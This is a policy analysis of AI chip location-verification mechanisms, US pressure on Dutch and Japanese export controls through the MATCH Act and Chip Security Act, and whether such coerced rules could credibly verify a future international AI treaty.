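# Chip security rules adopted under US pressure, and whether other states could trust them to verify an AI treaty

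## AI chips, export rules and what a treaty verifier must do

AI chips are processors built for data centres, where thousands of them work together to train or run large AI models. The United States restricts their export, mainly to keep the most capable ones out of China, and Congress is considering rules that would require exported chips to have a way to verify their location. Washington also presses allies that produce chips or chipmaking machines to match its controls. Researchers have proposed using the same location checks to show whether countries are keeping a future international agreement on AI. Whether one system could serve both purposes depends partly on engineering and partly on whether countries that had no part in creating it would accept its results.

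Suppose a country such as Japan or the Netherlands requires location verification on every AI chip it exports, mainly because Washington has threatened penalties against its firms. One of these chips goes to a data centre in Malaysia. Some years later, the United States, China, India, Malaysia and others agree to limit the largest AI training runs, and each declares the sites where it keeps its chips. The location system reports that the chip is still at the Malaysian site. An official in Beijing or New Delhi then has to decide whether that report counts as evidence.

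The case is invented, and the US pressure that allies complain about today concerns chipmaking machines rather than location reports. But using the same chip mechanisms for export enforcement and treaty verification is a current proposal. Avellar and Grunewald's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) is in effect a manual for US export enforcement, and it adds that the mechanisms could also help monitor international AI agreements. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls chip location critical for both purposes.

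### Who makes the chips

No country makes an advanced AI chip alone. American companies, mainly Nvidia, design most of them, and TSMC in Taiwan does most of the manufacturing. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, put TSMC's share of the world's advanced semiconductors at over 90 per cent in 2023. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung supply most of the fast memory that sits beside the processor. The Dutch firm ASML is the only company that sells the lithography machines needed for the finest circuit patterns, and Japanese firms provide much of the other equipment and many of the chemicals. Each step takes decades of know-how and a great deal of capital, and buyers tend to settle on the one or two best suppliers, which leaves little room for latecomers.

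This concentration makes a common rule possible. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an agreement among the producing states, which could then require location verification and other security features in every new top-end chip. The concentration also explains why the United States puts pressure on other producing states. According to *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), from the Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online, the United States has no monopoly on chipmaking equipment, so its restrictions reach the whole supply chain only if the Dutch and the Japanese align with them. An American official might not dispute that account. Washington's main means of pressure is extraterritorial control, which applies a national export rule to goods that foreign companies make and sell abroad. One example is the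 foreign direct product rule, under which the United States claims authority over certain foreign goods because US technology went into making them.

However, Huawei and other Chinese firms also make AI chips, and a rule attached to allied chips would not cover theirs. This gap matters a lot for a treaty, though it hardly matters for export control.

### How a chip proves where it is

The usual method relies on timing. A server at a known place, which engineers call a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key held in its hardware and returns it. The signature identifies the chip, and because the number is new each time, nobody can record an old reply and replay it. The server measures how long the exchange took. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, roughly two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, so a round trip of *T* milliseconds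 sets a limit:

maximum distance = (*T* ÷ 2) × 200 km

A 10 ms round trip means 5 ms each way, which puts the chip within about 1,000 km of the server. If the server is in Singapore, the chip is not in Shanghai, about 3,800 km away.

A fast reply proves that the chip is near, but a slow one proves very little, because internet traffic takes detours and an owner with something to hide can add delay. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), gives the example of a data packet that travelled 11,050 km to get from Moscow to New York, which are about 7,500 km apart. The study proposes a fixed limit in milliseconds. If a chip takes longer to reply, the regulator cannot rule out that it is somewhere forbidden. Someone has to choose that limit and decide what happens to a compliant data centre with a poor connection. A stricter test assumes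 that signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, which no cheat can beat. In rough trials with real network data, IAPS found that compliant chips close to a server might fail this test more than half the time.

Network timing locates a chip more precisely when there are servers nearby. In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) measured network delays between rented machines and public servers at known locations. One set of measurements could not be used to tell a machine in Sofia from one in Reykjavik, and the smallest circle it gave for the machine's location had a radius of 3,168 km. For an Nvidia B200 chip, they used 168 probes around the world. The nearest probe received a reply in 0.79 ms, so it was within 79 km of the chip. These measurements placed the chip within 44 km of its claimed site and excluded all 11 decoy locations.

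Who owns the servers matters as much as the physics of signal timing. Nvidia is developing its own version, which will time replies to servers that Nvidia runs, according to Avellar and Grunewald. IAPS lists the takeover of a landmark server among the main attacks, and considers it a particular risk where the server is on territory the adversary controls. The adversary is known in an export-control system, but under a treaty each party is a possible adversary of every other. A Chinese official has the same reason to worry about a server in Virginia as an American official has to worry about one in Shenzhen.

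Checking a chip's location by timing its replies has other gaps. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip might extract its secret key and answer from another machine. They propose identifying chips by their physical quirks instead. Timing also fails while chips sit in crates or warehouses, since an unplugged chip cannot reply. Inspectors can fill some of these gaps, but they can also be deceived. Avellar and Grunewald cite a 2026 US indictment alleging that smugglers showed inspectors dummy servers with copied serial-number stickers while the real ones were already in China.

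Even a perfect location report would show only roughly where a chip is, not what it is computing. Verifying a treaty on training runs would require much more. Harack, Trager and colleagues judge in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today, but probably could after several years of serious work.

### What parties ask of a verifier

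Treaty verification means gathering and analysing information to judge whether a party is meeting its obligations, according to a panel of government experts whose report the United Nations (2007) published. The panel worked by consensus and included officials from the United States, China and Russia, so officials from all three countries accepted this definition. Harack and colleagues call the party trying to show that it is complying the Prover, and the party examining the evidence the Verifier. Under many treaties every state plays both roles, but under a US export rule Washington is always the Verifier and the foreign buyer is always the Prover.

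In 1988 the UN General Assembly endorsed sixteen principles of verification, which are the most widely accepted list of requirements for a verifier. *Principles of Verification* (Hinderstein, 2003) reproduces them. They concern arms control, and nobody has agreed that they govern AI, but they are the obvious starting point for a Chinese or Indian lawyer.

Treaty verification requires timely, "clear and convincing evidence of compliance or non-compliance", not just leads to investigate. Export enforcers set themselves a lower standard. Avellar and Grunewald regard a mechanism as useful if it makes evasion more expensive, even if a determined smuggler can still get round it. False alarms are also more serious under a treaty, because they amount to accusing a government of a violation, whereas a regulator can follow one up with a phone call.

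The principles also require that verification proceed without discrimination, that all parties have equal rights to take part in it, and that it cover every relevant weapon, facility and activity. A system built only into allied chips would not meet the coverage requirement, and Washington might object because China's home-made chips would go unchecked.

The equal right to take part implies access to the evidence, although this is not written in the principles. A state can check a verdict ("chip present" or "chip missing") by redoing the arithmetic if it receives the signed replies, the timings and the server positions. Otherwise, it has to trust whoever issued the verdict. Alpay and Alpay took a similar approach, using public measurements that any outsider can fetch to repeat the calculations.

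Such openness conflicts with secrecy. The United Nations panel wanted verification balanced against legitimate security and commercial concerns, and Harack and colleagues treat this conflict as the central political problem for some AI agreements. A full map of a country's AI chips would be valuable to its competitors, and even more valuable to anyone planning to bomb or hack the chips.

The 1988 list calls for periodic review of the verification system and warns against abusive requests for inspection, but it gives an accused state no procedure for contesting a finding, so individual treaties have to supply one. For chips, that procedure would need to cover mundane but likely disputes, such as those over a cut cable, a failed key or a server whose clock was wrong.

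Two further principles apply to the Malaysian chip. The parties to an agreement carry out verification themselves, or an organisation does so at their request and with their explicit consent. A method can be judged adequate and acceptable only within a particular agreement. Therefore, no existing system, American or otherwise, can count as approved before treaty negotiations begin.

The criteria in the American policy debate look rather different. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University, judges location methods by verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. These are sensible tests for a regulator choosing a tool, but none of them covers whether the state under inspection has any rights in the process.

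### Accurate, neutral, legitimate

Arguments about chip security mechanisms often conflate accuracy, neutrality and legitimacy. A system is accurate if its reports match the facts, and neutral if its findings do not depend on any one party's interests. Legitimacy is the belief, or the justified claim, that an institution has the right to make and apply its rules.

A verification system can be accurate, neutral or legitimate without being the other two. A location service could be right about every chip it checks and still be partisan, if its operator checked Chinese data centres daily and American ones never, or withheld results that would embarrass an ally. A service that made random errors could still be neutral. Legitimacy does not guarantee accuracy either. In the 1980s the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites, had states' formal consent to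 its inspections but failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme.

Problems of accuracy, neutrality and legitimacy need different remedies. Adding landmark servers improves accuracy, but it does not make the system more neutral if one government controls them all. Joint control, in which no single state can run, change or switch off the system alone, addresses neutrality. An Indian official might still ask why India should accept rules that others wrote. Better timing data will not resolve that objection, because it concerns the legitimacy of the rules.

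### Coerced and negotiated rules

Harmonization means that several countries adopt the same or equivalent rules. It is coerced if a state adopts the rule mainly because a stronger state would leave it worse off if it refused. It is negotiated if each party could tolerate the consequences of refusing and helped write the text. Most cases fall between these extremes. A government may give in to a threat but still win changes to the wording, or it may have wanted much of the rule anyway and use foreign pressure as an excuse at home. Motives are hard to observe, so outsiders usually have to judge from the timing, the text and what ministers said before they signed.

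The current dispute over chipmaking equipment shows that the same controls could be either imposed by the United States or agreed with its allies. The MATCH Act, a US bill, would impose American controls where allies fail to match them. Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026) reports that the EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, opposed the bill, saying that "controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed". He also offered closer coordination with Washington "on an equal footing". He objected to how the controls would be adopted, which left room for him to accept much of their content.

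Even a rule that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands negotiated as equals would have a drawback for third states, meaning those that are neither the United States nor an ally that adopted its chip rules. China and India, for example, would have had no part in writing it. Free negotiation among allies may make the rule look less like an American order, which has some value, but it shows only that the allies consented.

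International law offers little help to a state that objects to this kind of pressure. Article 52 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, as reproduced by the Asian-African Legal Consultative Organization (AALCO), makes a treaty void if a state obtained it "by the threat or use of force" in violation of the UN Charter's principles. The Convention has 118 parties, according to the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* status page, and the rule on force is also customary law. At the United Nations Conference on the Law of Treaties, which drafted the Convention, a group of mainly African, Asian and Latin American states wanted "force" to include economic and political pressure. Western governments feared that this would give states an easy way out of inconvenient treaties. As a compromise, the conference adopted a separate *Declaration on the Prohibition of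 Military, Political or Economic Coercion*, which condemns such pressure but does not make the resulting treaties void.

A Japanese or Dutch export regulation is even further outside Article 52, because it is domestic law and the article covers treaties. Neither China nor India would be the coerced party, either. Threats of trade penalties against allies would therefore leave the allied rules legally sound, and probably also any later AI treaty that relied on them. But the threats would make the rules harder to trust. A state negotiating a treaty is free to refuse any method of verification it does not believe in, so the official in New Delhi needs no legal ground to reject the report from Malaysia.

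## How the United States presses allies to match its chip rules

The United States can credibly threaten to apply its chip rules abroad because nearly every advanced chipmaking machine contains American parts or derives partly from American technology, and US law treats either link as grounds for jurisdiction. If an allied government doesn't write a rule that satisfies the United States, American officials can apply their own.

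### How US law reaches a Dutch machine

ASML's NXT:1980i is an older lithography machine that prints circuit patterns by shining deep ultraviolet (DUV) light through a thin layer of water, a technique called immersion. ASML assembles it in Veldhoven, the Netherlands, with optics from the German firm Zeiss. The light source usually comes from Cymer, a San Diego company that ASML owns. A 1980i ordered by a Chinese chipmaker travels from the Netherlands to China and never enters the United States.

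US export rules can apply to a foreign-made machine because of the American parts in it. Normally, a foreign product bound for China falls under those rules only if controlled American content makes up more than 25 per cent of its value. For a machine worth €60 million, that would mean more than €15 million of controlled American parts. But the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control office of the US Commerce Department, can lower the threshold to zero for particular products, so that a single controlled part brings the product under the rules.

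The foreign direct product rule depends instead on how ASML made the machine. If ASML used certain American technology or software, or built the machine in a plant whose main equipment was produced with such technology, BIS can treat the machine as a "direct product" of that technology and claim authority over it. Under newer versions of the rule, the chips inside the machine also count. A March 2026 draft of the MATCH Act, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), covers foreign goods with chips "presumptively designed or produced, directly or indirectly" using technology, software or equipment under US export rules. Almost every chip factory in the world has some American equipment, so in practice this covers nearly anything with a computer inside, including lithography machines, which contain many computers.

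A machine's parts or technology restrict its sale only if BIS also controls that type of machine and requires permission to send it to the buyer's country or factory. If the 1980i and its buyer meet both conditions, ASML needs a BIS licence as well as any Dutch one. It has to identify the factory, describe what the customer will do with the machine, and wait for a decision. BIS refuses applications under a "policy of denial" and normally refuses them under a "presumption of denial", though in the second case the applicant can try to persuade it otherwise. Repairs and software updates may also need licences, which matters because the machines run for decades and need constant maintenance.

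Shipping without a licence could bring a civil fine of twice the value of the sale, or €120 million for a €60 million machine. Wilful violations are crimes, with fines of up to $1 million each and prison terms of up to 20 years. In 2023 the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for selling foreign-made drives to Huawei in breach of the foreign direct product rule. BIS can also cut a company off from American goods and technology, which would probably hurt ASML more than any fine because ASML would lose the main source of light for its machines. A company with no American suppliers, staff or customers could ignore most of these penalties, but ASML and Tokyo Electron, Japan's largest maker of chipmaking equipment, have all three.

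### The Dutch and Japanese controls of 2023 and 2024

In October 2022 the United States restricted its companies' sales of advanced chipmaking equipment to China. American manufacturers complained that Dutch and Japanese competitors could pick up the lost orders. Officials from the three countries met in Washington in January 2023 and reached an understanding, but did not publish its terms. That March the Dutch government told parliament that it would require licences to export the more advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion lithography machines, and its rules took effect in September. In July Japan began to require licences to export 23 types of equipment.

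American pressure explains the timing of the 2023 Dutch and Japanese export controls, but their content is less clearly American. *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act* (Faisal, 2026) describes the Dutch restrictions as adopted under US pressure, and the sequence of events is hard to explain otherwise. However, neither government named China as the target, each wrote its own technical list, and the Dutch left out older machines such as the 1980i, which US officials also wanted to restrict. Both governments cited security, and the Dutch were already withholding licences for ASML's most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light. The controls therefore look mostly like a negotiated compromise, though a government that gives in to a powerful ally has good reason to describe the result as its own security decision.

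In October 2023, the United States extended its export controls to machines that Dutch rules had left out, such as ASML's 1980i. Any American content now brought such a machine under US rules if it was going to a Chinese factory that made advanced chips. The rule exempted machines that the exporting country controlled itself. For almost a year, ASML needed American permission to sell some Dutch machines that the Dutch government did not restrict.

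In September 2024 the Netherlands put the 1980i and its sister model, the 1970i, on its own control list, so ASML would now apply for licences to The Hague instead of Washington. Reinette Klever, then the Dutch trade minister, cited security reasons. ASML called the decision a technical change and kept its financial forecasts, which a new restriction on an important market would normally have affected. The Dutch government gained the power to issue the licences, but only by controlling machines that it had chosen not to control the year before. Of the decisions in 2023 and 2024, this one is the closest to coerced harmonization, because Washington had already carried out its threat and refusing would have left the restriction in place with American officials in charge of it.

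That summer, according to press reports, US officials had also warned allies that they might use the foreign direct product rule against ASML and Tokyo Electron. On 2 December 2024 BIS issued a new version of the rule for chipmaking equipment but exempted some thirty countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, expecting them to run equivalent controls. South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia got no exemption. A month later the Dutch government announced licence requirements for more measuring and inspection equipment, again on security grounds.

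The December rule combined an explicit threat with a real concession. Exempt governments kept control of their own licences, and their companies didn't have to deal with BIS. However, the United States decided which foreign controls were equivalent to its own, and it could remove countries from the exempt list at any time. The allies' own view of the security risk may well have made them readier to cooperate, but the exemption was valuable only because the rule would otherwise have applied to them.

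### What the MATCH Act would require

BIS could grant those exemptions at its discretion. The MATCH Act would replace much of this discretion with a timetable. Under the House draft of March 2026, US officials would have 60 days after enactment to list the equipment and Chinese factories the act covers. They would start talks with allied supplier countries immediately and brief Congress on progress within 90 days.

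By day 150, each ally would need two sets of controls. The first would stop exports of the listed equipment to anywhere in China and other "countries of concern", which include Russia, Iran and North Korea. Existing factories owned by companies based outside those countries, such as Samsung's in Xi'an, would be exempt. The second would require, and then refuse, licences for sending a much wider range of goods to the listed Chinese factories and for servicing any such goods already there. The ally could instead use other controls "having the same practical effect".

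The draft covers all DUV immersion machines, "regardless of overlay or other performance characteristics". Overlay measures how precisely a machine aligns one layer of a chip with the next, and earlier rules used it to separate newer models from older ones like the 1980i. The draft would remove the distinction the Dutch drew in 2023 and end their 2024 policy of considering applications for the 1980i case by case.

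If any ally missed the deadline, US officials would have to name that ally to Congress and issue regulations extending American controls to its equipment. They could claim jurisdiction over the machines directly or restrict the use of essential American components in them. The Cymer light source in a 1980i would be an obvious component to restrict. Officials could postpone the deadline once, by up to 90 days, but only if an ally was already taking "concrete, verifiable steps" towards controls at least as strict as the American ones.

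An ally that complied later would have no guarantee of relief. Under the draft, officials "may" lift the US controls once the ally has matched them, but "shall" reimpose them within 60 days if it then weakens its rules. The act would expire after five years. It gives allies no vote on which machines or factories are listed. Their governments could argue their case in the talks, but the US government would decide whether they had done enough.

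Lawmakers have disagreed about how hard to push. The Senate sponsors described a 150-day limit after which the Commerce Department would have to act, according to *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026). In April, Representative Michael Baumgartner offered a House text that gives allies longer, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It sets a 240-day limit and calls for a presumption of denial, which leaves some room for exceptions. It also requires a report to Congress on the state of negotiations, any agreements reached, and the steps allies have agreed to take to "jointly control" the equipment.

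The substitute is easier on allied governments than on their companies. If diplomacy failed, BIS would write to the chief executives of foreign equipment makers to explain their obligations under US law and the penalties for breaking it. The substitute also bars officials from granting an extension that would harm American companies' technological lead over allied competitors. An extra 90 days might make it easier for the Dutch government to reach an agreement, but the consequences of not reaching one would be much the same. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 36 to 8 in April, according to Faisal.

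### Why its supporters want it

The House draft names Huawei, the chipmaker SMIC and more than a dozen other Chinese companies that it describes as important to China's military. It says adversaries are exploiting gaps in the current controls, and that the United States and its allies should close them together and ensure "a level global playing field". The United States has an obvious commercial interest in this, but the enforcement argument is also sound, because American limits achieve little if SMIC can buy a similar machine from Tokyo Electron.

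Supporters of the bill also worry about delay. The provision for extensions mentions the risk that China will stockpile equipment in the extra time, which helps explain why the sponsors want a fixed deadline. Years of quiet diplomacy have produced controls with different technical limits in different countries, so Chinese buyers can turn to the countries with looser limits. Stanciuc reports that support for the bill in Washington has grown since the press reported spying allegations connected with Nvidia.

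ASML disputes the security case. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, has argued that limits on sales would only push Chinese rivals to develop their own tools faster, according to Stanciuc. ASML has a stake in this argument but could still be right. The House draft covers machines for which no country of concern makes a comparable product in high volume, and a ban gives Chinese firms a stronger reason to produce one. Supporters of a ban can reply that China has been trying to replace foreign equipment for years. The two sides disagree about how much a ban would speed up that effort, and whether the years gained in the meantime are worth it.

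### The Dutch response

The Dutch government has opposed the bill since at least June, when members of the cabinet travelled to Washington twice in a short period. NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026) describes the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, as mainly irritated after talks with his American counterpart. In September Prime Minister Rob Jetten was still confident that the two governments could reach a compromise, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten* (2026).

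By mid-November the tone had changed, and the foreign ministry said that each country should set its own export rules and that extraterritorial measures were "unacceptable between partners". On 26 November Sjoerdsma told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that the restrictions went "far, far too far" (Quell 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). He objected to the content of the rules as well as their origin, so an American promise to consult more politely would not satisfy him.

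The same day, the Dutch parliament urged Congress not to pass the MATCH Act "in this form" (Nieuws.nl, *Kamer roept Amerikaans Congres op om Match Act niet aan te nemen*, 2026). In early December it sent American lawmakers a letter, an unusual step for one parliament to take towards another (Nieuws.nl, *Tweede Kamer vraagt VS exportbeperkingen ASML te stoppen*, 2026). Members of parliament warned that Washington might undermine the technological advantage it wanted to protect (The Hague Insider, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*, 2026). On 4 December Jetten said his cabinet would also write to Congress (Nieuws.nl, *Kabinet waarschuwt VS voor beperkingen ASML*, 2026).

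ASML expects about 20 per cent of its sales this year to come from China. Faisal cites an estimate that Chinese factories hold 343 of its DUV immersion machines. Work on machines that customers already own, in China and elsewhere, brought in about €3.29 billion of ASML's €11.66 billion in sales in the third quarter of 2026. If ASML could no longer service its machines in China, it would lose income from equipment it had sold legally, sometimes years earlier, and the factories might eventually have to stop production.

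So far the Dutch have relied on persuasion. They are working with the European Commission, Germany and France against the bill, and Jetten plans to raise it with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Jetten argues that Washington and Beijing both need European lithography, which is true of few other European technologies, and that the United States has no interest in seeing ASML lose ground to competitors. Faisal says that if the bill passes anyway, the government will formally ask Washington not to enforce it. That request would be a weak countermeasure because the law would order US officials to act.

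The European Union has stronger tools. Its Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023, lets it answer economic pressure with tariffs or with limits on access to its market and public contracts. An older law, the blocking statute, forbids European companies to comply with certain foreign laws, and the Commission could try to add the MATCH Act to the list. If it succeeded, ASML would have to break either European or American law. The steps that Dutch ministers announced in November and early December are much milder than either instrument, probably because a trade conflict with the United States could cost the Netherlands more than the bill would.

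On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach the bill and two other chip measures to the annual defence bill. His was the last approval needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The version in the package would give allies 150 days to match American rules. Negotiators had softened the rules on servicing, so that ASML would need American permission to maintain restricted machines in China instead of being banned from doing so. This would benefit ASML if Washington grants the licences, but it would also let American officials decide whether a Dutch company could service those machines.

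The MATCH Act now has a good chance of becoming law because it is part of the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. It could still be removed, since Nvidia successfully lobbied last year to have a different chip measure taken out of the bill. As of 7 December 2026, Congress had not passed the act. Sjoerdsma was making an urgent trip to Washington that week to try to stop it, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch minister rushes to Washington to stop US MATCH Act chip restrictions* (2026).

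### No ally has yet adopted a chip security mandate

All of this pressure has concerned chipmaking equipment. Washington has not yet forced an ally to require location verification or any other security feature in the chips themselves, and neither House text of the MATCH Act includes such a requirement. The Chip Security Act, which is in the same defence package, would lead to tracking requirements for American exports, but no allied government is known to have adopted similar requirements.

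The United States might press allies to match its chip rules less often than the dispute over ASML suggests. Nvidia is an American company, so the United States can impose requirements on its chips without asking Taiwan or Japan to pass a law. Nvidia has also begun to act on its own. Faisal reports that on 30 November it announced that companies renting out its chips from data centres abroad would have to adopt software that can track processors for US government audits. Those companies' governments had no formal part in the decision.

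The United States would need its allies' help for AI chips that their companies design, and perhaps for inspections of data centres on their territory. A law modelled on the MATCH Act could press them for that help by setting a deadline for adopting equivalent security rules and imposing American controls on any country that missed it. Taiwan would probably find such a demand harder to refuse than the Netherlands has found the current one, because TSMC depends on American equipment and customers, and Taiwan relies on the United States for its defence.

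## What the proposed US chip security rule would create, and who would control it

The Chip Security Act would create a system for detecting when smugglers take exported AI chips to China or other restricted countries, and the US Secretary of Commerce would make nearly every decision about how it works. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the first version in May 2025. The most recent full text is *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, which Representative Bill Huizenga (2026) offered in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

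That text may not be final. According to Faisal, congressional leaders had not published the defence package by 4 December. In *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, Chris McGuire (2026) expects Congress to pass three chip measures by the end of the year.

### What the act would require

Under Huizenga's text, the Secretary would first study which chip security mechanisms could reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted a chip, and what they would cost. A report to Congress would follow within 210 days of enactment, proposed regulations within 270 days and a final rule within a year. From then on, a covered chip would need a mechanism before anyone could export it, re-export it to another country or transfer it within a foreign country. A Malaysian cloud company that bought Nvidia servers and later sold them to another company in Johor would still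 have to follow the American rule. The act covers processors designed or marketed for AI data centres and the computers that contain them, but not ordinary central processors or network switches.

The mechanism does not have to be electronic. The Secretary could accept audits or inventories at the buyer's site, a company's signed statement that all its chips are accounted for, timed replies to a "trusted landmark server", or any other method that shows "with significant confidence" that a chip has not gone to a restricted country. Laiba Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the audits are only "periodic", and that owners who know when inspectors are coming can move incriminating equipment beforehand. Rehman has no legal training, but the point is sound, and Huizenga's text has the same wording. Commerce could order surprise visits but would not have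 to.

The June text also gives the Secretary more discretion than the version a House committee passed in March. The March version required reliable verification "to the maximum extent practicable". The June text requires it only to the extent consistent with the recommendations the Secretary has sent to Congress, so the Secretary could keep the requirement weak by recommending little.

Within two years of enactment, the Secretary would begin a second round by assessing whether the mechanisms needed improving, for example to resist tampering. The Secretary would repeat the assessment annually for three years and could require the improvements. Each report to Congress could also recommend looser export controls for countries whose chips carry the mechanisms. That would give a government like Malaysia's a reason to welcome them, although Washington would decide how far to loosen the controls.

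### Who would make the decisions

The Secretary would write the rules in consultation with the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. Chip companies, security experts, researchers and the public would have a right to be heard. A foreign government could presumably comment too, but Huizenga's text gives it no formal role.

The mechanisms have to show whether chips have gone to "destinations of concern". These are countries under a US arms embargo (including China, Russia and Iran) and "any other country determined by the Secretary". A single US department could therefore add India or Brazil, and the text sets no criteria for additions and no procedure for a country to object.

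The rules on attestation (the signed statements) favour American companies. A company with its headquarters in the United States, or one of its subsidiaries, could attest for its data centres abroad if it kept continuous control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. Anyone else could attest only if the Secretary found them reliable. This would suit Amazon or Microsoft, which run their own data centres around the world. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) defines verification as one party's ability to attest to another's actions. Under the act, an American cloud company would report on its own actions to its own government.

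The text does not specify who would run the landmark servers, or who would have to trust them. The Commerce Department could run them itself, leave them to chip designers, or hire a contractor.

The Secretary could keep a record of every covered chip abroad, with its location and current user, and could require anyone who designs, makes, sells, guards or ships the chips to supply the information. Companies that only manufacture chips, such as TSMC, would not have to provide the security mechanisms, but they could apparently still be required to supply information for the record. With such a record, the US government would know where most of the AI computing power in other countries is. The text provides no way for those countries to see or correct the record.

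The rules could also require a report to BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has stayed out of a destination of concern. Owners would first get a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism, so a fault such as a cut cable need not lead to an accusation. But they would have to account for any chip that stops responding. It is reasonable to require this of a company holding controlled goods, but much harder to require it of a government.

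An owner who disagreed with Commerce would have few ways to challenge it. The text applies two provisions of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main US export-control statute. One lets Commerce keep much of the information it collects confidential, and the other exempts its decisions from most of the usual rules on court review of government agencies. Both are normal in export control, where officials want to protect their sources and act quickly.

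Finally, the Secretary could waive any of the requirements, but only after finding that the mechanisms unduly burden American competitiveness and are inconsistent with national security, and that other major exporting countries have not dealt with a large supply of foreign chips outside the rule. Congress would get 30 days' notice and a quantitative analysis. For example, if Huawei began to win customers in the Gulf because its chips came without tracking, Commerce could consider waiving the requirements. The waiver makes commercial sense, but under a treaty it would let one party end the checks because they were hurting its exports.

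### Kill switches and other limits

Nvidia and foreign buyers have worried about kill switches, which let someone disable a chip remotely. Huizenga's text says that nothing in it may be construed to "direct the Secretary" to require kill switches or geofencing, which stops a chip from working outside a permitted area. The same wording applies to location checks that need physical changes to hardware and anything that would meaningfully weaken a chip's cybersecurity.

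Under this clause, the Secretary has no duty to require kill switches, but is not banned from requiring them. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill, overstates the protection when it cites similar wording to claim that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches. The second round of assessments would cover methods for preventing "unauthorized use", and the Secretary could then require the ones judged appropriate. American officials would have a good argument that Congress did not intend this to include kill switches, but a Chinese official would probably care more about what the text allows.

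Some of the act's supporters want more control over how chips run. Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor, plans to introduce a stricter bill next year that would require a licence to operate an advanced AI chip, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). A chip would have to show its licence before it could connect. Whoever issued the licences could presumably stop a chip by withdrawing its licence.

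Because the act would not change the hardware, it would be cheaper and quicker to apply, but this also limits what the system could do for a treaty on training runs. One scheme that Harack and colleagues consider workable would need special verification hardware in data centres and a separate data centre that the parties had verified jointly, and the act would create neither.

It also does not direct the Secretary to apply any requirement to chips inside the United States, where American companies run many of the world's largest AI data centres. Huizenga's text lets the requirements vary "by geographical region and by party". An enforcement agency with few inspectors has good reason to watch a new reseller in Singapore more closely than a university in Norway. A treaty could also allow for different levels of risk, but its parties would want a say in who counted as risky.

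One provision does take account of foreign law. When Commerce proposes the regulations, it must explain how they would work in countries with data privacy laws or data localization laws, which require certain data to stay within the country. If those laws call for a new approach, the regulations must be flexible. Malaysia, for instance, might ask to keep the raw records on a local server and send the United States only the results. Under the text, Commerce would decide whether to agree.

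### Nvidia's requirement for foreign cloud companies

Nvidia has started building part of this system without waiting for Congress. Its 30 November requirement for foreign companies that rent out its chips, often called "neoclouds", relies on a tool called Fleet Intelligence. The tool identifies each Nvidia product and checks its location so that BIS can audit the results, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). Dylan Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) reports that the tool is free and that Nvidia presents the requirement as a way to combat smuggling.

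Fleet Intelligence already covers more than 100,000 data-centre processors. But Nvidia has not said when the requirement will start, which chips it includes or what happens to a company that refuses, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). It also has not said whether BIS will receive data outside audits. The tool relies on signed reports that work only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, so older models such as the H200 would need another method.

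A buyer in Malaysia or India has little say in this. It can accept Nvidia's terms or look for another supplier, but there are few good ones. Nvidia could change the software or the terms without a vote in any legislature.

Officials in Beijing would probably consider Nvidia's ties to the US government when deciding whether to trust its servers, even though a private operator that wants to sell chips almost everywhere might seem more neutral than a US department. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, described the new measures as part of an effort "to protect American technology and sustain America’s ability to compete and lead", IANS reports. When Nvidia's board reinstated him on 23 November, it said that input from senior US officials had given it confidence that his return posed no national security risk.

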